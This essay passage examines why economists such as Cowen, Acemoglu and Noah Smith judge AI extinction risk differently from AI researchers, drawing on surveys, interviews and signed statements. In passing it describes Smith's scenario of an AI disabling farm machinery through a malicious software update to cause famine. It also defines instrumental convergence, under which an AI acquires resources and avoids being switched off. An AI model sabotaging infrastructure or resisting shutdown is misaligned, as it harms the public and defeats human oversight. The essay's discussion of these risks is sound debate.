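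Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The panel includes economists, but the results combine them with computer scientists, AI company employees and policy researchers. More than seven billion people could also survive such a catastrophe, so the question is not about extinction.

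None of these surveys includes economists' own estimates of extinction risk. Pollsters tend to ask economists about growth and jobs. For example, beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. So nobody has shown that economists see less danger of extinction than AI experts who expect equally powerful systems.

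Surveys of AI researchers have produced mixed results on how worried the profession is. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the respondents to a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined because he thought many questions were asked from an existential-risk perspective. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, the result overstates the profession's concern.

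Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words. Existential risk did not make the top ten, and only 3 percent named it as their greatest worry. Researchers who named other concerns may still take the risk seriously, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction can worry more about a lesser harm that seems certain. An economist who worries more about jobs than about extinction may have the same priorities as many AI researchers.

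### Whether economists reason alike

Economists do give similar reasons for expecting modest growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, describes the comments economists wrote to explain their forecasts. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, to work that still needs people, and to shortages of power and chips. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, since none ever has. Some also mentioned existential risk from AI as an extreme outcome that could affect growth.

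The skeptics' arguments about extinction have much less in common. Cowen relies on the limits of foresight, Acemoglu on the limits of the technology, Hanson on law and competition, and Smith on the wisdom of very intelligent machines. Acemoglu's main reason for calm would no longer hold in the future Hanson expects, where machines are far more capable than people.

Shared training could still explain the skepticism if it makes doom feel implausible to economists before they look for reasons. This explanation is hard to test because any argument a skeptic offered would count as support for it.

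People outside economics also use arguments that economists favor, such as the idea that people respond to danger before it becomes extreme. In the institute's survey on catastrophic risk, some forecasters doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

### What changed economists' minds

Economists became more concerned about AI in 2026 before economic data gave them much reason to. In May, Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who writes about technology and the economy, quoted a press report that most of them still saw little sign that AI was disrupting the job market but were beginning to "take seriously the possibility that it could someday soon".

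The July statement on AI and the economy was stronger. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The Decoder names Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* highlights the signatures of Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson, who had long played down fears about AI and jobs.

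The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. This is the kind of sudden break economists are supposed to distrust. The signers seem to have responded to progress in the technology, which counts against the idea that they respond only to economic data. But they endorsed this as a possibility rather than a forecast. Fortune described them as people who admit they can't see clearly and are demanding better information.

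Acemoglu's interview with Cowen, recorded for Conversations with Tyler on July 15, two days after the statement appeared, fits the idea better. Acemoglu kept his forecast modest because firms still lacked useful applications. If small and medium-sized businesses could buy such applications ready-made within two or three years, he said, that would be "a game-changer". He was waiting for economic evidence, and Cowen also used economic evidence when he pressed Acemoglu to revise the forecast, citing Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation and soaring revenue. They discussed AI at length, but neither mentioned extinction.

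Noah Smith changed his mind for a different reason. In early 2023 he argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not destroy humanity. He reasoned that because they could only talk, they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or teach someone how to destroy humanity, perhaps by explaining how to make a biological weapon.

In February 2026 Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion that he had overlooked the importance of computer code being a language too. A model can learn code more easily than most languages because a computer can check whether it works. Language models could therefore act through software, without having to persuade anyone. Smith was now "a lot more worried" about the kind of catastrophe that would kill people. He didn't give a probability, so his estimate could have risen from 0.1 to 1 percent or from 5 to 50 percent.

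One of his new fears is that AI could cause starvation. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines in rich countries run on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. An AI could then disable the machines with a malicious update, and he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. If people stop learning to program because AI does it for them, fewer will be able to repair the damage.

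Smith's scenario is more convincing as a terrible famine than as extinction. Many people would probably survive, because the world normally stores enough grain for about three months and hundreds of millions of small farmers use little or no computerized machinery.

Even so, he changed his mind when he saw what the technology could do, which is evidence against the idea that economists respond mainly to economic data. Cowen had used nearly the same argument before GPT-4, but he replaced it with one that no new AI system can disprove.

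Smith also gives personal reasons for his tone. He wrote an especially gloomy post that month partly because his rabbit was ill. He had always assumed that something posthuman would eventually replace humanity, which he attributes to the science fiction he grew up reading. His hopeful version of that future comes from the novels of Iain M. Banks, in which powerful AIs look after people who are mostly no longer needed. Many people who worry about AI would call that a permanent loss of control. Smith finds it sad but not terrifying, and the novels he likes explain that reaction better than his training in economics does.

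### Economists who signed warnings

Standard economic tools don't by themselves lead economists to dismiss the risk of extinction. Jones used growth theory to calculate how much society should spend to prevent it, and Halperin looked for signs in interest rates that investors fear it. These few exceptions don't disprove a tendency toward dismissal across the profession.

Public statements provide further examples:

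| Statement | What it asks for | Economists among the signers |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Erik Brynjolfsson and Gillian Hadfield |
| Call for AI red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Acemoglu |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Acemoglu |
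| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Research and policies for AI's economic effects | Acemoglu, Johnson, Brynjolfsson, Stiglitz, Krugman, Bernanke and others |

The prominent signers displayed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist, and Hadfield, who has degrees in law and economics, but not Cowen or Acemoglu. Brynjolfsson also helped organize the July 2026 statement warning about jobs, so an economist who warns about jobs may also take the risk of extinction seriously.

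Acemoglu's signatures are more surprising. He signed the red-lines appeal, which suggested negotiations on preventing AI from replicating itself or playing a role in nuclear war, according to Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI*. A month later, in October, he signed a statement backing a ban on superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind it. More than 71,000 people have signed that statement.

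He could support the ban without thinking extinction likely. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists the dangers he writes about, which are economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of freedom, before extinction. He told Cowen that his target was the pursuit of AGI through large language models, which he thinks takes too much energy and money. A ban would fit his preference for investing in specialized tools for workers instead. Still, his skepticism about extinction has not led him to oppose strict limits, whereas Cowen argues against slowing down.

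### Other explanations

Cowen's general optimism explains his position better than his training does. In the interview with Acemoglu, he predicted that a well-educated 20-year-old who avoids motorcycles will live to about 100, partly because of AI. That prediction is compatible with only a small risk of extinction. If everyone would otherwise live to exactly 100, a 1 percent chance of extinction each year would cut a 20-year-old's life expectancy to about 75, and even a 0.1 percent chance would cut it to 97. Cowen may have been thinking only of ordinary causes of death, but he was still making a confident forecast about a world with advanced AI.

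Cowen was also willing to discuss invented probabilities. When Acemoglu suggested a 30 percent chance that the companies building the largest models would not capture most of AI's profits, and admitted he was "just making it up", Cowen asked why the figure wasn't 95 percent. If Cowen habitually distrusted made-up numbers, he would have questioned the 30 percent itself.

Cowen's belief that America must stay ahead of China explains the policy he favors better than it explains his view of the danger. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent could oppose an American slowdown for the same reason, if they thought a Chinese system would be more dangerous.

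Acemoglu's views follow more directly from his work on institutions. He has spent decades studying how small groups gain and use power, and he sees AI as another case. Cowen asked him why he worried about centralized power when free models, many of them Chinese, may be only nine months behind the best and keep the market competitive. Acemoglu said he went back and forth on the question, but that large language models have a centralizing tendency because they gather all available data into one system. Both used economics but leaned towards opposite conclusions about where power will go.

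Cowen and Acemoglu also disagree about experts. Cowen said that an educated elite mostly knows best and that he would leave policy to it as far as possible. Acemoglu blames that attitude for the crisis of liberalism. If Cowen applied his view to AI, he would have to give some weight to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He could answer that the experts are divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Both are computer scientists, so training in that field doesn't determine a person's view of the risk either.

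Some economists may dismiss the warnings because the main arguments first appeared on blogs and forums rather than in journals. Cowen's demand that worried people "join the discourse of science" suggests this. The same survey of 111 AI experts indirectly supports this explanation. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But their lack of concern could explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject silly seldom read much about it. Cowen must be familiar with these arguments, since he has discussed them for years.

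Different views of AI's capabilities explain Acemoglu's doubts and Smith's change of mind well. They don't explain Cowen's position, because he was willing to call a model AGI in April 2025 and remained calm. They also can't explain a general difference between economists and AI experts, since the two groups expect almost the same progress by 2030.

Even if a future survey found that economists see less danger than AI experts who expect the same advances in AI, their training might not be the cause. People who already trust markets and distrust predictions of disaster may be more likely to choose economics. Researchers met this problem when they asked whether studying economics makes people selfish. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that business students at the University of Zurich gave less than others to funds for needy students, but the difference existed before their first lecture.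 A similar study of AI risk would ask economics students to estimate the risk when they begin their degree and again when they finish.
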